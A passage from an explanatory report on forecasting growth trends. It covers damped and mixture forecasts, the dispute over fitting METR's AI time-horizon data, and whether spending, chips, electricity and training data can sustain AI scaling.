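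More recent methods have not overturned these results. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) re-scored forecasts for 1,000 monthly series from M4. Theta and an average of three simple smoothing methods, one of them damped, were 7–9% more accurate than a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change. Four of the original M4 entries were more accurate than every large pretrained model in the comparison, including Google's TimesFM-3. However, the improvement over a forecast of no change doesn't show that a damped trend is more accurate than an undamped one.

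The evidence is less direct for technologies that grow exponentially. Gardner and McKenzie compared damping with a straight line on an ordinary scale, which already implies falling percentage growth. Gardner (2006) describes a later method for damping multiplicative trends, which suit percentage growth. The longest lead time in the 1985 test was also only 18 months, because only the monthly series had 18 held-out observations. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) says that constant trends produce forecasts that are too high at longer lead times, but it covers retail forecasting, which has little in common with forecasting technologies such as solar panels.

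Forecasters also disagree about when to damp a trend. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, objects to a rule that shrinks the trend towards zero when the forecast period is longer than the data history. He forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles customers will redeem, and airline mergers often leave him with a short relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth. He also questions pulling a recent trend back towards the long-term one. A lasting slowdown at first looks like a short-term departure from the long-term trend, so this rule would produce forecasts that are too high as growth ends.

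### Mixture forecasts

A *mixture forecast* gives each possible future a probability. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, with a 10% chance each year that growth stops for good. After five years, it is more likely than not to still be on the trend line, so the median forecast is the trend value, 32 times today's level. The mean is about 21 times today's level, because the cases in which growth stops early pull it down.

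After ten years, the median is only 2⁶, or 64, because a trend with this yearly chance of ending has a better than even chance of lasting six years but not of lasting seven.

| Years ahead | Trend value | Chance of still being on trend | Median | Mean | Damped trend, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 59% | 32 | 21 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 35% | 64 | 402 | 58 |
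| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12% | 64 | 143,000 | 240 |

The damped forecast in the last column is the average number of doublings in the mixture, converted back into a level. McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, justify damping with a model in which the trend varies at random. In Gardner's simpler account, a trend holds for a while and then changes suddenly, after an average of φ/(1 − φ) periods. With φ = 0.9 that is nine years, which matches a 10% yearly chance of stopping.

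A damped trend gives only a central path, whereas the mixture shows how far apart the outcomes are. At ten years, the quantity is about as likely to be at 1,024 as to be stuck at 8 or below, and the damped forecast of 58 isn't a possible outcome. Farmer and Lafond argue that a single-number forecast can be dangerous when uncertainty is large, because planners need to know how likely different outcomes are. A mixture gives them those probabilities without requiring a ceiling or date for the slowdown, and it stays close to the trend line at short lead times.

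The mixture also helps a forecaster interpret a surprising measurement. Suppose measurements again scatter by half a doubling, and one taken after a year shows no growth. That result is two standard deviations below the trend, and it is 7.4 times as likely if growth has stopped as if it continues. It therefore raises the probability that growth has stopped from 10% to 45% (from odds of 1:9 to 7.4:9). The forecaster should take the result seriously, but growth is still slightly more likely to be continuing than to have stopped.

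The forecast depends on the yearly chance that the trend stops. If that chance were 5%, the median forecast for ten years ahead would be 1,024, and if it were 20%, it would be 8. The forecaster has to estimate the chance from the age of the trend, the record of similar trends or a known limit, because the mixture doesn't provide it. A limit may make the chance rise from year to year.

The ten-year median also depends on the assumption that growth stops completely. If the quantity instead doubled every two years after the break, the median would be 256 rather than 64. A fuller mixture would also include a possible acceleration and add the ordinary forecast errors of local extrapolation to each path.

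### The costs of forecasting too high or too low

The best forecast for a plan depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a battery maker has to decide today how much factory capacity to have in five years, and demand follows the mixture above. Capacity that nobody needs wastes money, while too little capacity loses sales. The cheapest plan on average is the smallest capacity that has at least this probability of covering demand:

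cost of a missing unit / (cost of a missing unit + cost of a surplus unit)

There is a 27% chance that demand in five years will be at most 4 times today's, a 34% chance that it will be at most 8 times today's, and a 41% chance that it will be at most 16 times today's.

| Cost of a surplus unit, compared with a missing one | Required probability | Capacity to build |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 32 |
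| Equal | 50% | 32 |
| Twice | 33% | 8 |
| Three times | 25% | 4 |

If two companies had different costs, they could agree about future demand and one could still be right to build eight times as much capacity as the other. If they argued about whether growth would slow, their disagreement might come from the difference in costs without their realizing it.

Gardner found that an undamped linear trend consistently overestimated demand in a U.S. Navy system for spare parts, which led to what he calls "ridiculous levels" of stock. Compared with the existing method, which assumed no trend, a damped trend would have cut the money tied up in parts by 7%, or $30 million. Alternatively, the Navy could have spent the same amount and reduced the average delay in filling orders from 32 days to 26.

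Planners should also check how a forecasting competition scores errors before they adopt its winner. Castle and colleagues show that a percentage error used in M3 and M4 favours high forecasts. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 150 counts as a 40% error, while a forecast of 50 counts as a 67% error. The battery maker, whose surplus capacity is expensive, needs a measure that penalises high forecasts more than low ones.

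A company can reduce both costs by building in stages. If the battery maker can add capacity within two years, it has to plan only two years ahead, when demand has an 81% chance of still being on the trend line. If surplus and shortage cost the same, it would build four times today's capacity now instead of 32 times, and decide on the rest once it has more data. Smaller factories may cost more per battery, which the company has to weigh against the risk of building 32 times today's capacity and not needing it.

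## The dispute over METR's time horizons

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found an inflection point in June 2025, eight months earlier. METR had found exponential growth in mostly the same data, with no sign of slowing. The two fits differ mainly in how they count errors, and both can now be checked against METR's measurements of several newer AI models.

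### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and other METR researchers introduced the time horizon in March 2025. They estimate it in four steps.

1. Collect tasks that a program can mark as solved or unsolved. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people between about a second and 30 hours.
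2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate.
3. Run each AI model on the tasks several times, and fit a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the time horizon.
4. Plot the logarithm of each leading AI model's time horizon against its release date, and fit a straight line.

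Alexander Barry of METR, in a post of March 2026, gives the curve in step 3 as

p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As in the equation for benchmark scores, σ is a logistic curve and dates play no part, so the method doesn't assume that growth over the years is S-shaped.

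For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. Under the formula, a model with these values solves half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 1.2-hour tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time and others never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its running results, reports this pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5, whose time horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

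The slope of the straight line in step 4 gives the doubling time, which was about seven months in the original paper. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) repeated the measurements with more and longer tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but 89 days since 2024.

The new tasks also changed the time horizon estimates for older AI models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4, although the models themselves had not changed.

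METR considered fitting an S-curve to the time horizons but rejected it because it had seen no evidence that growth was slowing and because early data barely constrain an S-curve's ceiling.

### A sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Their simplest curve is an ordinary logistic one, fitted to the time horizon itself rather than its logarithm. Its inflection point is 6 June 2025.

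The paper argues that a plateau is at least plausible and that recent gains lie on the nearly straight middle part of the curve. Its stated aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and it also calls continued exponential growth plausible. Parts of the paper make stronger claims. The abstract, for example, states that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods.

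Ge and colleagues don't report the ceiling, but their inflection date allows a rough estimate. On the scale METR used at the time, OpenAI's o3 (released 16 April 2025) had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and GPT-5 (7 August) had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. A logistic curve through both values with its inflection point on 6 June reaches about 112 minutes on that day, and its ceiling is twice that, or roughly 3.7 hours. The fitted curve may not pass exactly through these values, so its ceiling may be a little higher or lower.

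Such a curve rises by only about a quarter between GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, while a doubling time of four months would give a rise of about 80%. The early bend therefore depends heavily on the last few of the 15 measurements.

### Errors in minutes and errors in ratios

Ge and colleagues chose their curve by minimising the squared error in the time horizon itself, whereas METR minimised the squared error in the logarithm of the time horizon. The table shows the effect of this difference when a curve is 50% too high for each of three AI models.

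| AI model | Time horizon | Error in minutes | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 2 | 4 | 0.16 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 46 | 2,116 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 68.5 | 4,692 | 0.16 |

If a fit counts errors in minutes, GPT-5 has more than a thousand times the weight of GPT-4. The best fit can then have almost any error for the early AI models if that brings the curve a few minutes closer to the latest ones. For example, the curve with a ceiling of 3.7 hours gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 38 seconds instead of 4 minutes, and GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second instead of METR's estimate of around two seconds. These misses add almost nothing to the total error in minutes, but they would be large enough to rule out the curve if errors were measured in logarithms.

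On a logarithmic scale, the time horizons up to 2025 show no downward bend, so nothing in the data pulls a sigmoid toward a nearby ceiling if the fit gives each AI model a similar weight. This is probably why METR found an inflection point far in the future when it tried a sigmoid in its original paper.

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by mean squared error. The last column shows the square root of that error, which gives the size of a typical miss.

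| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two sigmoids multiplied | Probability of the task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Error in logarithms | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied | Probability of the task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials combined | Probability of the task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

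The single sigmoid had an advantage because it was the only curve fitted by optimising the measure used in the comparison. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and that their combined curves have more parameters than METR's.

A curve with a typical miss of five minutes is also partly fitting noise, because the data are less precise than that. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that the error bars on time horizons had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. For GPT-5, that is a range of about 70 minutes to four and a half hours.

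Errors that grow in proportion to the measurement are a good reason to use logarithms. Someone might still prefer minutes because they think AI models from 2019 are little help in estimating growth in 2025. They should then exclude the old results openly and admit that the fit rests on a handful of AI models, which is very little data for estimating three parameters.

### Two sigmoids multiplied together

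Ge and colleagues give a causal argument for a slowdown as well. They think base AI models, trained on growing amounts of text and computing power, improved exponentially and then began to level off. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, started a second wave of progress by adding training in step-by-step reasoning. They represent this as

time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

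where *base* and *reasoning* are sigmoids that depend on the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. The reasoning part counts only for AI models trained to reason. When they fitted this to METR's task results, the base sigmoid had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared.

The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler case, in which n sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. The product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection point.

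The result follows because the relative growth rate of a product is the sum of the relative growth rates of its factors. In suitable units, each sigmoid grows at a rate of about 1 long before its inflection point and about 0 long after it. The product of four sigmoids therefore starts with a growth rate of about 4, which falls to about 3, 2, 1 and then 0 as each sigmoid passes its inflection point. Because the growth rate only falls, the curve can only bend downwards on a logarithmic scale.

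METR's doubling time shortened after 2024, which the simple product can't reproduce. The fitted version can, because its reasoning part contributes only once reasoning AI models arrive. The theorem therefore supports the claim that growth will slow if nothing new is added, but it doesn't describe the data that Ge and colleagues fitted.

Whether the trend continues depends on whether new advances arrive, as successive techniques did in hardware. Ge and colleagues write that only knowledge of the field can settle whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

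The two-sigmoid forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. In this forecast, the reasoning sigmoid is at half its ceiling in June 2026 and the base sigmoid is past half of its own, so together they leave less than two doublings of further growth.

### What later AI models showed

Comparing the single sigmoid with later results requires converting its ceiling to METR's new scale. METR's revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, and the same increase would raise the ceiling from 3.7 to about 5.8 hours.

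The table lists later results. The figures for the first three AI models come from METR's data file as of October 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces.

| AI model | Date | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
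| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is twice the 5.8-hour ceiling, but its interval extends just below 5.8 hours, so this estimate alone doesn't rule out the ceiling. The whole interval for Claude Mythos Preview lies above the ceiling. That result is incompatible with a curve that flattens out below six hours, and the June 2025 bend did not happen.

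METR published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes on the old scale, above the paper's fitted ceiling of 3.7 hours. It was weak evidence, because the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, but adding Opus 4.5 to the 15 AI models in the fit would have raised the ceiling.

The same results do not prove that growth is exponential. On the new scale, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 hours in August 2025. A doubling time of seven months, as in METR's original paper, would give 7 hours by March 2026, which is also below the interval for Claude Mythos Preview. A doubling time of four months would give about 12 hours, which is well inside the interval. The data therefore fit a faster exponential that began around 2024, but they also fit growth that is still speeding up or a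 one-time jump.

The two-sigmoid forecast has not been tested as clearly, because it allows up to two more doublings after June 2026 and METR's task suite could not measure time horizons that long. Other evidence points against a plateau in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's AI models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025.

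### Four curves that fit equally well

Although one S-curve failed, a better method might still find the shape of the trend. Moss (2026) tried one in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together, as Ho and colleagues did for whole benchmarks. He then let ability follow four different curves over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

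The four curves were about equally good at predicting results left out of the fit to METR's revised data, but their forecasts differed widely. The table shows when an AI model would reach a 50% time horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) and of 125 years under each curve. Moss took the 125-year threshold from a forecast of fully automated programming.

| Curve for ability | One month | 95% range | 125 years |
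|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating growth) | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Saturating (S-curve) | Almost never | – | Almost never |

Moss used successes and failures on tasks rather than time horizons in minutes, so his results don't have the single sigmoid's weighting problem. He still couldn't rule out a curve that levels off. This supports Ge and colleagues' more modest claim that METR's data are compatible with a plateau, even though they were wrong about the bend they dated.

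Each range assumes that its curve is correct, so a forecaster who gave all four curves some probability would need a range that starts in early 2027 and has no end date.

Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, whereas the revised data Moss had used start later. He expected the earlier results to narrow the choice to the straight line and a power law that accelerates slightly. Moss then added the earlier results and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well. The older AI models introduced a kink around the time reasoning models arrived, and no single smooth curve fits it well. Moss argues that a forecaster may do better without the older data.

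Moss's power law could have described growth slower than exponential, but the fit favoured growth faster than exponential. This is some evidence against a gradual slowdown that had already begun by early 2026, but it does little to rule out a ceiling that takes effect later.

Moss and METR also disagreed about time horizons at 80% success, because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. An AI model may have an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty but a much lower chance on a one-hour task picked at random, since the hardest tasks lower the average. For the newest AI model in his data, Moss estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for tasks picked at random, while METR estimated 42 minutes.

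Moss first thought that METR had measured success on tasks of average difficulty, but withdrew the claim after Kwa explained the method. Moss and Kwa did not settle why their figures for random tasks differ so much. The disagreement affects the level of the trend far more than its slope. Even a tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months.

A forecaster can also predict a slowdown by identifying a source of growth that is expected to run out, as Moore did in 1975, rather than by relying on the shape of the curve. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI model for solving problems, took up a sizeable share of the computing budget.

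### What a doubling of the time horizon means

A straight line on METR's chart shows steady progress only if each doubling of task length (the time a human needs) makes a task harder by about the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length, instead of assuming that every doubling adds the same amount.

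The relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI models was close to a straight line for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

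Their curve also predicted results better than a strong version of METR's method. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models scored better on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest AI models.

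Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each AI model's ability without converting it to human time. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR's trend line may therefore accurately record a steady rise in ability, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

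This finding means that the tasks alone can make the time horizon grow more slowly, even when AI progress is steady. Suppose ability rises steadily and the time horizon doubles every four months. If each doubling of task length beyond 16 hours adds twice as much difficulty as before, the time horizon will start doubling every eight months, although AI is still improving at the same rate. If each doubling adds half as much difficulty, the time horizon's growth will suddenly accelerate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty must stay the same for longer tasks.

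They also plot the chance of success at several fixed task lengths, and growth looks much less dramatic on these charts. This is because, in METR's formula, doubling the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by 2^β, or about 1.5 if β is 0.6.

| Time horizon | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 22% |
| 2 hours | 60% | 30% |
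| 4 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 78% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 84% | 60% |
| 32 hours | 89% | 70% |

A 32-fold increase in the time horizon raises success on 1-hour tasks from 50% to 89%. An employer who wants to give 1-hour tasks to an AI model will see steady but modest gains, and 11% of the tasks will still fail after that increase. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so, like a benchmark score, it has to flatten even if progress doesn't slow. The time horizon is therefore the better measure of growth over several years, although the success rate is a better guide to how useful a model is for a known job.

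### The end of the task suite

To measure a time horizon, METR needs some tasks that an AI model solves and some that it doesn't. By 2026, the best AI models were solving many of the longest tasks, and in May METR added a note to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's David Rein urged readers to take the organisation's warnings about noise literally. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

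The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, covers three and a half doublings, or 14 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. If growth had stopped for most of a year, a single measurement this imprecise might not have shown it.

That interval mostly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. Barry also tested how much other reasonable choices affect the result for Claude Opus 4.6.

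| Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 hours |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks whose contents are private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counting every short task as solved lowers the time horizon, even though it improves the AI model's record. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% success at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so no data constrain the curve beyond that length.

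The correction for task lengths is necessary because the human times are imprecise. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be those whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the results of the strongest AI models. Barry is very uncertain about the size of the correction, which could be anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

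Errors of this kind can also distort the trend. Overestimating all task lengths by the same percentage would not change the doubling time. But METR has no human completion times for most of the longer tasks, and Kwa acknowledges that a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make the acceleration of 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. He is more confident about the long-run slope because the time horizons in the full series span several orders of magnitude.

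In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of evaluations in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

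AI models performed worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Each is a single result rather than a trend, so neither shows whether progress on such work is slow or merely started from a lower level.

### From the task suite to ordinary work

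Some critics accept that the line is straight but doubt that it measures anything important. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. He lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR had acknowledged, including automatic scoring, no other people or AI systems to deal with, and few penalties for mistakes. Kwa reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. But METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, so a shorter time horizon doesn't necessarily mean slower growth.

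Later criticism also concerns the growth rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI completed in real work were far shorter than the extrapolations implied. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

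Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, because ordinary scatter in the data can hide a change for a long time. The tasks may also have changed. Employees choose what to give an AI model, and if they hand over harder work as it improves, its success rate will rise more slowly than its ability. METR avoids this problem by giving every AI model the same tasks, but has to replace them when they become too easy. Naam's comparison is still a reason not to use METR's doubling time to forecast how much office work AI will take over.

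## Whether the growth behind AI progress can continue

METR's time horizons show how fast AI systems have improved, but not what it would take to sustain that pace. Developers make better systems by spending more on chips and electricity, and by finding more training data and more efficient algorithms. Each of these inputs has its own growth rate and possible limit, so a forecaster can apply the limits method to them one at a time.

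### Spending

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the four largest American buyers of AI hardware (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. The table shows what they would spend if this growth rate continued and compares that with US output, assuming output is roughly $32 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year including inflation.

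| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 11% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 18% |

In 2030 the four companies would spend about as large a share of US output as all private investment in the country, from housing to factories, takes today. They also build abroad, so US output isn't a strict limit, but the comparison shows how soon growth has to slow. Nobody knows what share of output investors would accept, but doubling the assumed limit from 5% to 10% delays the date when spending reaches it by only about 16 months.

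The cash these companies earn is a nearer limit. According to *AI data centers*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building, and how much they can raise depends on the revenue investors expect.

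In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin estimates that $600 billion of yearly investment needs about $600 billion of yearly revenue to pay off, because chips have a limited lifespan. In July 2026 he expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of over $200 billion a year by December. By the same rule, the 2030 figure in the table would need about $7 trillion of yearly revenue. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, puts the pay of all the world's workers at about $60 trillion a year. Spending can therefore stay on its trend until 2030 only if investors expect AI to do a substantial part of the world's paid work.

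### Chips and electricity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing since then, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

Judging by prices, supply is probably the tighter constraint now. Wiblin reports that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, yet the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. He attributes this increase to demand growing faster than chip makers can expand. The number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year.

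AI developers' computing has grown faster than the total supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These two companies and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If they started from 25% and their computing grew threefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it after 7.6 years. At fourfold growth, it would take three years. Their growth would have to slow to that of the chip supply before then, because other companies want chips too.

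In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be in 2030. It measured size in FLOP, the number of basic calculations the chips perform. The largest run at the time was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the record was growing fourfold a year. The table gives Epoch AI's range for each limit and the years when the trend would reach the low and high ends of that range.

| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Trend reaches it in |
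|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2028–2032 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2030–2032 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2029–2035 |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2032–2035 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size the trend reaches by 2030, would probably be feasible. It expected electricity to limit growth first. Its estimate of the data limit is the least certain, with a high end more than 3,000 times the low end, but that range shifts the date when the trend would reach the limit by only about six years.

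The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on chips that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long, which spreads the energy use over more days. Together these changes cut the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the American company with the most power available could supply about 8 gigawatts to one run.

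Time would be a bigger obstacle than money. Epoch AI estimated that even if developers paid for every new power plant, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants in the United States wait an average of five years for a grid connection. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, so a developer who plans three to five years ahead could raise the limit on available power.

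Two years later, several parts of the forecast can be checked.

- **Chips.** Epoch AI assumed that production would grow by 30–100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these imply growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The actual figure of 2.5-fold is inside that range.
- **Data centres.** It expected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Epoch AI now lists one of about 1.1 GW, built by Amazon for Anthropic, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.
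- **Total power.** It projected about 30 GW for AI in the United States by 2030. By July 2026, AI was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, so this projection will probably prove too low.
- **Training runs.** The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times what the trend implied for that date. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the absence of a larger known run doesn't show that growth has stopped.

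In a later Epoch AI report, *What will AI look like in 2030*, Owen (2025) reached much the same conclusion, judging that developers could overcome the limits on data, power and cost through 2030. None of these checks tests what happens at the end of the decade, when the limits are supposed to constrain growth.

### Training data

Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens and that the public web had about 500 trillion. A training set that used the whole public web would be about 30 times as large.

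A common rule for efficient training is to increase the size of the model in proportion to the amount of data. The computing needed is proportional to model size times data, so 30 times as much data allows about 900 times as much computing, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If computing grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that in about five years, around the end of 2029.

Images and video might add about as much usable data as text. Developers can also generate data with an AI model, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that generating a whole training set this way could take about as much computing as the training itself. That would double the total computing needed, equivalent to a six-month delay if computing grows fourfold a year. The estimate is speculative, because poor generated data can make a model worse.

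*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It argues that AI training will use up the available natural text this decade, and that after 2027–2029 training compute will grow at only a quarter to a third of its present rate. Repeating the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years.

### Why slower spending need not slow AI equally

Computing gets cheaper over time, and better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* puts the gain from algorithms at about threefold a year and the gain from hardware at 1.4-fold. Researchers often multiply the three sources of growth (spending, hardware and algorithms) and call the product *effective compute*.

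| | Spending grows 77% a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.77 | 1.0 |
| Computing per dollar | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Computing bought (product of the rows above) | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Gain from algorithms | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Doubling time of effective compute | 4.1 months | 5.8 months |

The 2.5-fold growth in computing purchased matches the growth in chip sales that Epoch AI measured. If spending stopped growing, the logarithmic growth rate of computing would fall by 63%, but that of effective compute would fall by only 28%. This difference explains much of the disagreement with *Slowdown After 2028*, whose forecast of a three- to fourfold slowdown covers only computing.

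Flat spending would take full effect only gradually, because each year's chips add to those already installed. After years of 77% annual growth in spending, a year of flat spending would still increase the total invested by 43%, and a second year by 30%, not counting chips that wear out.

The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because researchers need computing to find better algorithms. Wiblin infers from Anthropic's documents that the company considers computing more important to its research than staff. If the gain from algorithms slowed by as much as the growth in computing, the doubling time would lengthen to about 11 months rather than 5.8. The hardware gain may also be smaller for now, since chip rents have been rising.

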